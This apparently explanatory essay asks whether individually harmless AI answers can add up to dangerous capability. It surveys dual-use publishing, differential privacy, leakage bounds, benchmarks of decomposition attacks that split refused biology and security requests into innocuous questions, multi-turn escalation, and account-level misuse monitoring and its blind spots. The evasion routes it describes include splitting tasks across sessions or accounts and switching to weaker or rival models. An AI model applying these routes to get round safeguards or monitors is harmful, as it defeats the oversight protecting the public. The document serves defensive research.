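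The six dissenters concluded that people could immediately use Fouchier's paper to cause harm. His altered virus seemed to them as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The journals would consider leaving out the methods only if researchers with a legitimate need could still get them, as NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) recounts. By March, the government had not found a secure way to share them. US policy allowed either open publication or classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, and classification was impractical for work that scientists had done in an unclassified setting.

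The US National Institutes of Health accepted the board's new advice in April. The Dutch government was then still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012).

The board withdrew its advice before either journal had tried publishing without the methods, so the reversal doesn't show whether withholding detail would have stopped an attacker. The majority changed its mind largely because it came to see these papers as less dangerous and more useful. It still wanted to withhold any further information that would let someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible.

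Both sides therefore accepted that detail could matter, but disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper contained details that did. In its November report, NSABB said such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". One of its four proposed criteria for restricting a paper was whether someone could misuse it with little further information and only readily available skills and materials. Applying that criterion is close to estimating *e* for the people of concern.

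Even without their methods, the papers would have carried an idea hazard, because they showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which scientists had not known. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference before the board reviewed the papers, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the alarmed headlines that followed. Skilled laboratories therefore already knew that the goal was achievable. But the board could not have suppressed the idea without also suppressing the warning it most wanted health officials to hear.

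Withholding detail can also delay the discovery that a danger is smaller than it seemed. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues argue that this severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later obtained samples, they found that existing antitoxins did neutralize the toxin.

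Unlike the journals, a chatbot can give an outline to one person and the method to another. Its overviews probably carry a smaller idea hazard than the H5N1 papers did, because most of what it explains is already in print. That is less true of models that make their own discoveries, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

Scientific publishing still mostly favours openness. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists several disputes over dangerous viruses, including H5N1, in which editors and reviewers eventually chose to publish. But some specialists want journals to leave out methods in certain cases. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends agreeing on criteria for such omissions and giving genuine researchers tiered access to high-risk data, which is roughly what the US government could not arrange in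 2012.

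## Can answers that are harmless alone add up to a dangerous one?

A developer could make each answer harmless on its own and still help an attacker who collects enough of them. Intelligence agencies and statisticians faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. Statisticians found a way to limit what a whole set of answers can reveal, and in 2024 AI researchers tried to do something similar for language models.

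### Secrets made of unclassified parts

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that would itself justify secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. The order was still in force in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026). Suppose a navy has published a ship's repair dates, and a supplier has announced a large delivery of food to the same port. A document that combines these facts might reveal when the ship will sail. Officials could classify that document and leave both notices public.

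The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can classify their own compilation but not one that an outsider builds from published items. A chatbot's developer faces the same difficulty, because the user does the compiling and the developer may never see the result. The developer can only withhold some of the harmless pieces.

When people request documents under freedom of information law, US agencies may also refuse to release a harmless item because an enemy could combine it with others. Lawyers call this reasoning the *mosaic theory*. Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* summarizes a 2005 article on it by David Pozen, then a law student at Yale. WNYC Studios reported that Pozen argued the theory is especially prone to abuse. An agency can claim that almost any fact might be dangerous when combined with others,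 and outsiders who don't know the other facts will struggle to prove otherwise. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to justify refusing to discuss most of biology. To avoid that, it needs some measure of how much each answer adds to a dangerous capability.

### Two averages and a salary

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, describe an imaginary company whose 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. It hires Rick, and announces that the average is now $505,000. Neither figure gives away anybody's pay, but together they give away Rick's:

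26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000

People can still be identified from data after their names are removed. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find the governor's record. Six people in Cambridge had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of those three who lived in his postal district. Sweeney later estimated that birth date, sex and postal district were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans.

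She then helped devise a stricter rule, *k-anonymity*, which requires each person in a published table to share their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. But two tables that each meet the rule can violate it when combined. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, a woman called Marcia is one of four indistinguishable people in a table of state employees, and one of four in a company's table of customers. Both tables list credit scores. Only one score, 613, appears in both groups, so anyone who knows that Marcia is in both tables can work out her score. An inspector who checked either table alone would have been right to pass it, just as a grader may be right to pass each of a model's partial answers.

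### From harmless statistics to differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from published statistics that they couldn't have learned without them. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes how this definition fails under formal analysis. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) recounts a proof by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor that no useful release of data can meet Dalenius's goal if there is no limit on what outside knowledge readers may have.

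Their example concerned Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. If you know that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, you can work out her height from a table of average heights, even though she isn't in the data. Similarly, a history of car theft helped the car thief only because of what he already knew.

Dwork's answer, in 2006, was to promise less. Under *differential privacy*, the published result must be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes her definition. For any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

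Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Here *K* is the procedure that produces the result, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Exact answers can't satisfy this definition unless they ignore the data, so the procedure has to add some randomness. *Randomized response*, a survey method from 1965, does this with coin tosses. Each person asked about an embarrassing trait privately tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and say yes or no according to the second coin. Someone with the trait says yes 75% of the time, and someone without it says yes 25% of the time. A single yes is therefore weak evidence that a person has the trait, but the researchers can still estimate how common it is. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

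Differential privacy also limits what several answers can reveal together, because the values of ε add up. If the same people go through two such surveys with fresh coins, the factor is at most 9, and ε is at most 2.2. The data's owner can set a maximum total ε in advance and stop answering once it is reached. The guarantee holds no matter how someone combines the results or what else they know.

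Differential privacy deliberately doesn't prevent harm from conclusions that would have been reached without a person's data. Suppose Rick smokes and takes part in a 1950s study which finds that smoking causes lung cancer. His insurer reads the study and raises his premium. The study has hurt him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so it hasn't violated differential privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that the framework exists to separate breaches of confidentiality from valid scientific inferences. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) adds that a rule limiting how far a publication may change readers' beliefs would force statisticians to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer.

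This is a serious obstacle to using the method for AI safety, because the facts a developer wants to withhold are mostly general facts about the world. How a virus spreads, like what smoking does to the lungs, does not depend on whose records are in the data. To keep such facts from attackers, a developer has to limit how much the attackers' beliefs change, and Dwork's definition avoids setting that kind of limit.

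### Measuring how far an answer moves a belief

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) try to limit how much a model's answers can change an attacker's beliefs. They object that most safety tests only check whether an attacker can force a model to produce forbidden text. They instead consider an *inferential adversary*, who learns whatever they can from the answers a model does give.

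Their measure uses two probabilities. The *prior* is how likely the questioner thinks a forbidden conclusion is before talking to the model, and the *posterior* is how likely they think it is afterwards. The conclusion might be the correct answer to a question about a pathogen, or a piece of working malware. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

leakage = posterior × log(posterior / prior)

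The table uses natural logarithms.

| Prior | Posterior | log(posterior / prior) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

A prior of 0.25 could represent a blind guess among four options. The bottom two rows show why the formula includes the posterior. In both, the probability rises ninefold, so the logarithm alone would rate them equally dangerous. But someone who ends at 0.9 is ready to act on the conclusion, while someone who ends at 0.009 still thinks it is almost certainly false, so multiplying by the posterior gives the first case a higher score.

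Glukhov and colleagues count only movement towards a forbidden conclusion as leakage, so they consider it acceptable if an attacker becomes convinced of a method that doesn't work. *Mutual information*, the standard measure in information theory, would count that misplaced confidence as information gained.

Under the formula, answers can also look much safer separately than they are together. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.1% and each answer multiplies the odds by nine. The last column shows the total a tester would get by measuring each answer alone, starting from 0.1% each time.

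| Answers received | Belief | Leakage from all of them together | Sum of the separate leakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 42% | 2.55 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 87% | 5.87 | 0.08 |

Each of the four answers would pass a limit of 0.05. Together they take the questioner from near-certain disbelief to a fairly confident yes.

### What the bound on many answers means

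Glukhov and colleagues propose that a developer choose a limit, ε, on the average leakage from any one answer. The limit has to hold for every question someone might put to the model, and for every prior in a chosen collection. They then prove a bound for *k* answers from separate conversations:

total leakage ≤ *k*ε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

If ε is 0.05 and someone collects 20 answers, *k*ε is 1.0, which is close to the 1.15 needed to go from a blind guess among four options to 90% confidence. To keep *k*ε down to 0.05, the developer would have to limit each answer to 0.0025. It would also need to know that the person will stop at 20 answers, which is hard if people can open new accounts.

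Rick's salary shows why the bound needs its extra term. Each average alone reveals almost nothing about his pay, so *k*ε could be close to zero. But once you know his pay, you can work out either average from the other, so the extra term has to cover nearly all of the leak. The term is zero if, given the conclusion, the answers are independent or fully determined. A developer can't assume either condition in general, and testing answers one at a time won't reveal how they depend on one another.

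The four answers that took a belief from 0.1% to 87% are consistent with the bound, even though their separate leakages add up to only 0.08, because the bound limits an average. The proof treats the questioner's beliefs and the model's answers as parts of one joint distribution, so the average covers cases where the conclusion is false as well as cases where it is true. If the questioner gives the conclusion a 0.1% chance, the cases where it is true and good answers would point towards it get only 0.1% of the weight in that average.

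That is a reasonable way to calculate what the questioner should expect to learn. It is less reassuring for a developer, who knows that the dangerous conclusion is true and that the model is well informed. The developer should therefore expect honest answers to push the questioner towards that conclusion. The bound also seems weakest for people who start out ignorant, the main group that withholding detail is supposed to protect against.

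### A guarantee that costs most of the answers

To show what a system that met their limit might look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapted the coin-tossing survey. Their system gives the model's real answer only some of the time, and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. The chance of a real answer is

ε / worst-case leakage

up to a maximum of 1. If ε is 0.05 and the worst-case leakage is 1.15, the model replies about 4% of the time.

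This keeps the average leakage from one request within the limit, but someone who asks 20 times has about a 59% chance of getting at least one real answer. If every real answer were the same and leaked 1.15, the average total leakage from the 20 requests would be about 0.68, which is within the bound of 1.0 for 20 answers but far from safe.

The proof assumes that a blank leaks no information, which seems right if the system tosses its coin for every prompt. If it tosses the coin only for prompts it considers risky, the questioner can infer from a blank that the prompt was one of them. Tossing it for every prompt avoids this, but then a student asking about photosynthesis also gets a blank 96% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if blanks are worthless, usefulness falls in exact proportion to the chance of a reply.

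The paper also proves a more general theorem, which limits how much a legitimate user can learn from an answer if the system keeps leakage below ε. This limit is high only if the user's question has little to do with the forbidden ones, or if the answer steers attackers towards permitted conclusions. A historian of medieval trade might lose nothing, but a vaccine researcher who needs nearly the same facts as an attacker can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to.

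The theorem gives an upper limit on usefulness, so a badly designed system could be much less useful. The coin-tossing system is probably badly designed, because it treats a detailed protocol and a vague overview alike. Partial answers could do better. If a developer could show that its high-level answers never leak more than ε, it could give them to everyone every time and return blanks only in place of other answers. But no developer has shown this, and the high-level answers that Uppaal and colleagues collected from 20 models don't suggest that it would be easy.

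### Whose beliefs, and beliefs about what?

To apply the theory, a developer has to decide which priors to protect against, but nobody can list what every questioner already believes. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone the developer leaves out, such as people like the car thief, who needed only one more fact. But including everyone can make the worst-case leakage very large. For someone who initially gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance and ends up certain of it, the leakage is 13.8. If that were the worst case, the model would reply about 0.4% of the time.

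The developer also needs to know which questions are forbidden and which answers to them are dangerous. This seems possible for a known poison, though a list of those questions and answers would itself be hazardous. It isn't possible for an idea that no expert has thought of.

A worst-case bound can be true but reveal little about ordinary use. Two people might learn nothing from the same 20 answers, one because she has already read a textbook and the other because he doesn't see how the answers fit together. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares several researchers with the 2024 one, acknowledges that combining harmless outputs requires knowing the structure of what you want to build. For example, a model that prints the alphabet has supplied every letter in a weapons manual, but only someone who already has the manual could put them in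 order. Accumulating answers should therefore help people who know what they are missing more than it helps complete beginners, unless the beginners can get the structure from somewhere else.

Leakage in this theory also differs from uplift. The prior is what the questioner believed before using the model, so the formula counts information from the model as leakage even if the questioner could easily have found it in a library. Replacing the prior with what they would have believed after searching the internet would bring the measure closer to uplift, but a developer would then have to estimate that belief too.

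Finally, the formula measures what a person believes, not whether they can act on it. A person might become 90% confident about which step of a laboratory procedure usually fails and still be unable to carry it out. The theory fits computer security better, because the forbidden conclusion can be the working code itself. But Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, where doing the work takes much more than knowing the answer.

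### Can filters succeed in theory?

Later theoretical papers have mostly confirmed that guarantees are hard to get, though several concern somewhat different dangers. Glukhov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that no general procedure can decide, from a program's description alone, whether it will behave acceptably. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can't determine. The researchers concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

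*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on external filters that check a model's prompts or outputs. It shows that for any model, there could be another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which use cryptography to hide a message until someone has done a certain amount of computing.

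They acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network to take more than $60 million.

The result on outputs has limited relevance to partial answers. It shows that some conceivable model could defeat every efficient filter, but not that a filter must fail on an ordinary, non-deceptive model. The harm in these outputs is also hidden so well that a human reader couldn't extract it without a key. It would have to come from acting on the output, for example by following a business plan with a concealed flaw. Leakage is nearly the opposite problem, because the reader understands each answer and the filter correctly classifies each one as harmless.

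*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a more hopeful result about a different kind of leak, in which a model's output gives away a secret message. It replaces mutual information, which has known flaws, with *maximal leakage*, roughly the most that an output can improve anyone's chance of guessing something about the secret. This measure doesn't require an exact list of priors, so it avoids one of the main difficulties with the 2024 theory. However, the guarantee is relative to a source that the developer already considers safe. The model can still leak whatever that source would, plus a fixed amount, so the guarantee wouldn't help if the safe source's own high-level answers were the problem.

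Two papers from August 2026 consider what happens over many answers. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) concerns the chance that a system stays safe throughout a conversation, so it deals more with systems breaking their rules than with leakage from allowed answers. In the general case, the guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of turns. If each turn has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 turns are all safe is 37%.

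*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) directly addresses the risk of combining allowed answers from separate conversations. Its main theorem links this risk to the risk already latent in the kind of data the model learned from, and the link tightens as the model gets better at imitating that data. If the data already supports a dangerous reconstruction, better training won't remove it. The theorem doesn't establish how often the data supports one, so that has to be measured in experiments.

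None of these results rules out a defence that checks several answers together. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues said they had not considered filters that combine several sources of information, though they expected such filters to remain vulnerable to accumulation. They recommended treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers seldom expect a perfect filter and instead control who has access and monitor what users do.

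## How much do accumulated answers help in tests, and can developers detect it?

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much help someone can get from a model with safeguards by asking it separate questions that look harmless. They posted the paper in June 2025 and later revised it to include GPT-5.

They asked seven models 50 hard biology questions directly, then sought the same answers by asking separate questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model that knows little biology, acted as the attacker and used the guarded model's replies to choose a final answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models. The ranges cover two versions of the procedure.

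| Guarded model | Asked directly | Through separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3–50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6–46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8–65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0–68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2–82.0% |

Scores rose most for the models that refused most often. o3-mini answered most of the questions when asked directly, so asking indirectly added little. With GPT-5, separate questions also worked much better than jailbreaks, the best of which scored 18.7%.

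### How much of the rise is real help?

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to about 50% exaggerates what the attacker gained. The 1.3% mostly reflects refusals, which scored zero. The questions were multiple-choice, apparently with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. The expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

A score of 45.3% corresponds to knowing 27% of the answers, and 50.6% to knowing 34%. GPT-5's replies therefore provided the equivalent of roughly 14 to 17 of the 50 answers, which is still a lot of help from a model that refused nearly all the original questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 28% to 33% when it went through the same procedure without a guarded model, so most of the help came from GPT-5.

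An attacker with a better free model would have gained less. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger downloadable models in the attacker's place:

| Downloadable model | Alone | With GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% |

Llama's low score alone is partly due to its own refusals. For someone who could run Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 added nothing measurable.

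The answer key supports the same conclusion. The researchers had no experts to mark the answers, so they kept only questions on which three strong models agreed: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 are free to download, and both had already given every answer in the key before GPT-5 took the test. The key may also contain mistakes that all three models share, in which case the test counts wrong answers as help.

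The researchers also kept only questions that Claude refused and small models usually got wrong. Only about 1% of the candidates remained, so the scores don't describe biology questions in general. The questions were also multiple choice, and a real attacker doesn't start with four options, one of which is correct.

It is also unclear how much of the help was leakage in the strict sense. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the separate questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, and both withheld help on the rest. Brown and colleagues didn't compare those answers with the developers' policies, so some may have been permitted and others may have been ordinary failures to withhold help. The tests also ran without the full safeguards of a deployed product, which might have blocked some replies or suspended the account.

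GPT-5 leaked less than o3 by either route. The difference can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone, but the result shows no sign that the training made accumulation worse.

The gains were smaller in computer security. Brown and colleagues had only 15 questions in that field, and the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

### Results on 2026 models

The problem has persisted in newer models, though not in all of them. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two harmful tasks. The tasks were to produce a simple incendiary weapon and to produce a *phishing kit*, a set of fake pages and messages for stealing passwords. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% when the task was presented as a single request, 26% when it was spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when it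 was split across separate conversations. Refusals became rarer as the work was spread out.

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, splitting the task made no meaningful difference. Isak and Dressman suggest that these models strike a different balance between capability and safety on the two tasks. If so, a developer can reduce the problem by changing how the model behaves, though this may make it less useful to harmless users.

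These success rates don't measure uplift. An autograder counted a run as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist, and half a phishing kit may be useless. The researchers also didn't compare the results with what someone could find by searching the web, which would probably turn up most of the same information about a simple incendiary weapon. Neither task involved biology.

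The evidence of added capability is stronger in computer security. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the 2025 paper, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on a set of difficult security exercises. The model solved none of them alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could call on GPT-5.2 agents, none of which saw the whole task. The solo attempts used a simpler set-up, which may account for part of the gain, but a rise from zero is hard to explain without the agents.

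Developers have seen the same pattern in real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in Iran who was building malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he divided the work into smaller sessions.

### Gradual escalation is a different problem

A conversation can also start harmlessly and gradually become harmful. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, built a test of this from 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios in 12 categories of risk. Each scenario has a plan of about four steps. A language model plays the user, follows the plan and adapts each message to the assistant's last reply. For comparison, the researchers also gave the assistant the whole aim in one message.

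They used 132 of the malicious scenarios for the final test. An autograder determined how often the assistant gave harmful help:

| Assistant | One message | Several turns | Several turns, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 0.76% |

For GPT-5-mini, the number of harmful conversations rose from zero to 19. Part of any such rise comes from the number of replies, because an assistant that replies four times has four chances to give a harmful reply. But this alone doesn't explain Llama's rise. If each reply had a 9.85% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, about 34% of four-reply conversations would contain a harmful reply, far below Llama's 86%.

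In this kind of escalation, the assistant eventually gives a reply that a grader can recognize as harmful, and the same transcript contains everything that led up to it. Accumulated answers may never include such a reply, and they may be spread across conversations that no single monitor reviews together. Guo and colleagues tested only single conversations, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a person comes back on other days.

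Their results are more encouraging for a monitor that sees the whole conversation. Their monitor is a small model that reads each new message in context and can advise the assistant to ask what the user wants the information for, steer towards a safer task, or refuse. It reduced harmful conversations with GPT-5-mini from 19 to one, while needless refusals of benign users rose only from 12.3% to 15.1%. The most effective off-the-shelf classifier still let eight harmful conversations through and raised needless refusals to 53.4%. The new monitor mostly relied on questions and redirection instead of refusals, so a well-timed reframed answer may protect better than refusing outright. However, the users were simulated, and real ones might lie more skilfully about their purpose.

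### What can a detector learn from one message?

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A detector would have to flag that question to catch him, but nearly everyone who asks it wants to buy fireworks, so almost all of those flags would be false alarms.

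Researchers often measure detectors by *AUC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The 2025 study compared separate questions derived from refused biology questions with similar ones derived from questions that models readily answer. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.60. It scored higher on jailbreaks, at 0.71, because a jailbreak still contains the harmful request in some form. Training the classifier on examples of each raised the AUC to 0.76 for the derived questions and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

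*Account-level monitoring* is the review of a user's activity across conversations instead of one message at a time. The version that Brown and colleagues tested has three steps:

1. A classifier scores every message the user sends.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring messages from the user's whole history.
3. A second classifier reads those messages together and judges the user.

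The second classifier could therefore process the car thief's questions about alarms and police tracing together, but a crime novelist or a nervous car owner might ask the same questions.

AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users when the second classifier was Llama-3-70B, a fairly capable model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it was the smaller trained classifier. Working out what several questions have in common takes some reasoning ability, so this kind of monitoring should improve as models do.

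### Why most alarms are false

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms when harmful messages are rare, because AUC doesn't depend on how common those messages are. Brown and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases and then made harmful messages rarer. The table shows what share of the flags were correct.

| Harmful share of messages | Judging each message alone | Judging the most suspicious together |
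|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Judging messages one by one becomes useless as harmful ones get rarer, because even a small error rate on a huge number of harmless messages produces far more false flags than real detections. Account-level review works much better when harmful messages are rare, because most harmless messages never reach the second classifier, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong.

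Dangerous users are also rare, which makes detection harder. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to people collecting answers for an attack. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is better than the monitor with an AUC of 0.86 could do. It flags 90 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is correct.

A second check that keeps 90% of the remaining dangerous accounts and clears 99% of the remaining innocent ones would leave 81 dangerous accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. A team of investigators could review that many, but banning them all automatically would punish about 12 innocent people for each guilty one. The second check would probably do worse in practice, because the same questions that got a vaccine researcher wrongly flagged by the first check could get them flagged again by the second.

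Published error rates also need to be applied to realistic traffic. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicted 88.3% of safety failures in conversations, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. Half the conversations in the paper's data were harmful. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, the same rate would produce 123,000 false alarms. That might be tolerable if an alarm only makes the model more careful for a few turns, but not if each one leads to a human investigation.

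### Tracking what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman think monitors should pay less attention to what users say they want and more to what users have received. Their proposed detector, Magnet, uses an expert-written list of the components each kind of attack requires. When a session produces one of these components, Magnet permanently records it for that user. It raises an alarm when the user has a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

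Harmless sessions add no ticks, so they can't hide the sessions that do, and an investigator can see why the system flagged someone. But in an ordinary week a web developer could collect a login page, code that sends email and a message about resetting a password, which are all parts of a phishing kit. Like the formal measure of leakage, Magnet needs experts to list the dangers beforehand, so it suits known weapons better than new ideas.

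Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also favour monitoring what a model does over what a user asks. They tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful requests that users had split into parts. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.86 for biology, because each transcript had the relevant evidence in one place, and much of the difficulty in detecting real accumulation is finding and assembling that evidence.

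Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tried to do that across many accounts while the agents were still working. Their system scores each transcript, groups it with similar ones from other accounts, and adds up the weak warning signs within each group. If a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most relevant transcripts together. In simulated traffic, the system caught distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that reads one transcript at a time, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

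The advantage narrowed as the researchers added more harmless traffic. One of their larger tests hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, or one in 100. A real service would presumably have a far smaller proportion of harmful conversations. Similar questions from different accounts can also be innocent, such as when 200 students do the same homework.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

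Developers already combine automated monitoring with human investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. Anthropic bans the accounts involved, adjusts its safeguards and sometimes informs governments or other companies. It used evidence from separate sessions to identify the 2025 espionage campaign.

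The September 2026 report applies this to biology, describing five cases of scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Subject of the research | What Claude gave |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Nothing for the original grant application, but later some editing of the research write-ups |
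| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis, interpretation and writing, from Anthropic's weaker models |
| How pox viruses disable the immune system | A complete grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour |
| Animal venoms as a source of medicines | Help building a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them |
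| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with the computational work and with quarterly progress reports |

The first case is the only one whose discovery Anthropic explains clearly. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about the proposed work and its planned location, a military research institute. It found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In the last two cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking the same restriction on where Claude can be used, and the classifier had let most of the work through.

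The classifier allowed this work by design. Anthropic built it to keep known, potentially catastrophic weapons out of the hands of novices, and these users were experts working on new molecules with plausible medical uses. It also allowed the pox virus application, which focused on weakening the virus. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes only part of what happened, because in three of the five cases Claude gave substantial help before Anthropic stepped in.

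Of the five cases, the bird flu case is the closest to accumulation. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the riskiest content, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. That may be right, but the help it describes includes designing studies and prioritizing experiments, which an expert might value more than any protocol. Anthropic had no comparison group, so its estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

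The research benchmarks label each user harmful or harmless, and a detector is right if it matches the label. In all five cases, by contrast, investigators read a great deal of material and still couldn't say whether anyone meant harm. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Better detection would find more such users, but developers might still not know what to do about them.

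### What monitoring can't reach

A monitor can only connect activity it has access to. As *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out, the good results for monitors that remember past activity come from tests in which they had access to the relevant history. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account. So do Brown and colleagues in the 2025 study, though they argue that using many accounts takes time and money and may itself look unusual. Banned users can also return quickly, as the operator of the platform in Anthropic's first case did within days.

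Answers from several companies are even harder to connect. The same platform eventually began using a competitor's more permissive model for biology requests that Claude would refuse, so neither company had a full record of what the platform's users learned. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected AI companies, but only after its investigation, and a competitor that chose not to investigate would have had no findings to share. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the biology cases, notes that no law required Anthropic to act.

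No company can monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer. Monitoring a guarded model therefore prevents little when a downloadable model is nearly as good, as Qwen3-235B was on the 50 biology questions. Monitoring is more useful when the guarded model is well ahead, as GPT-5.2 was on the security exercises.

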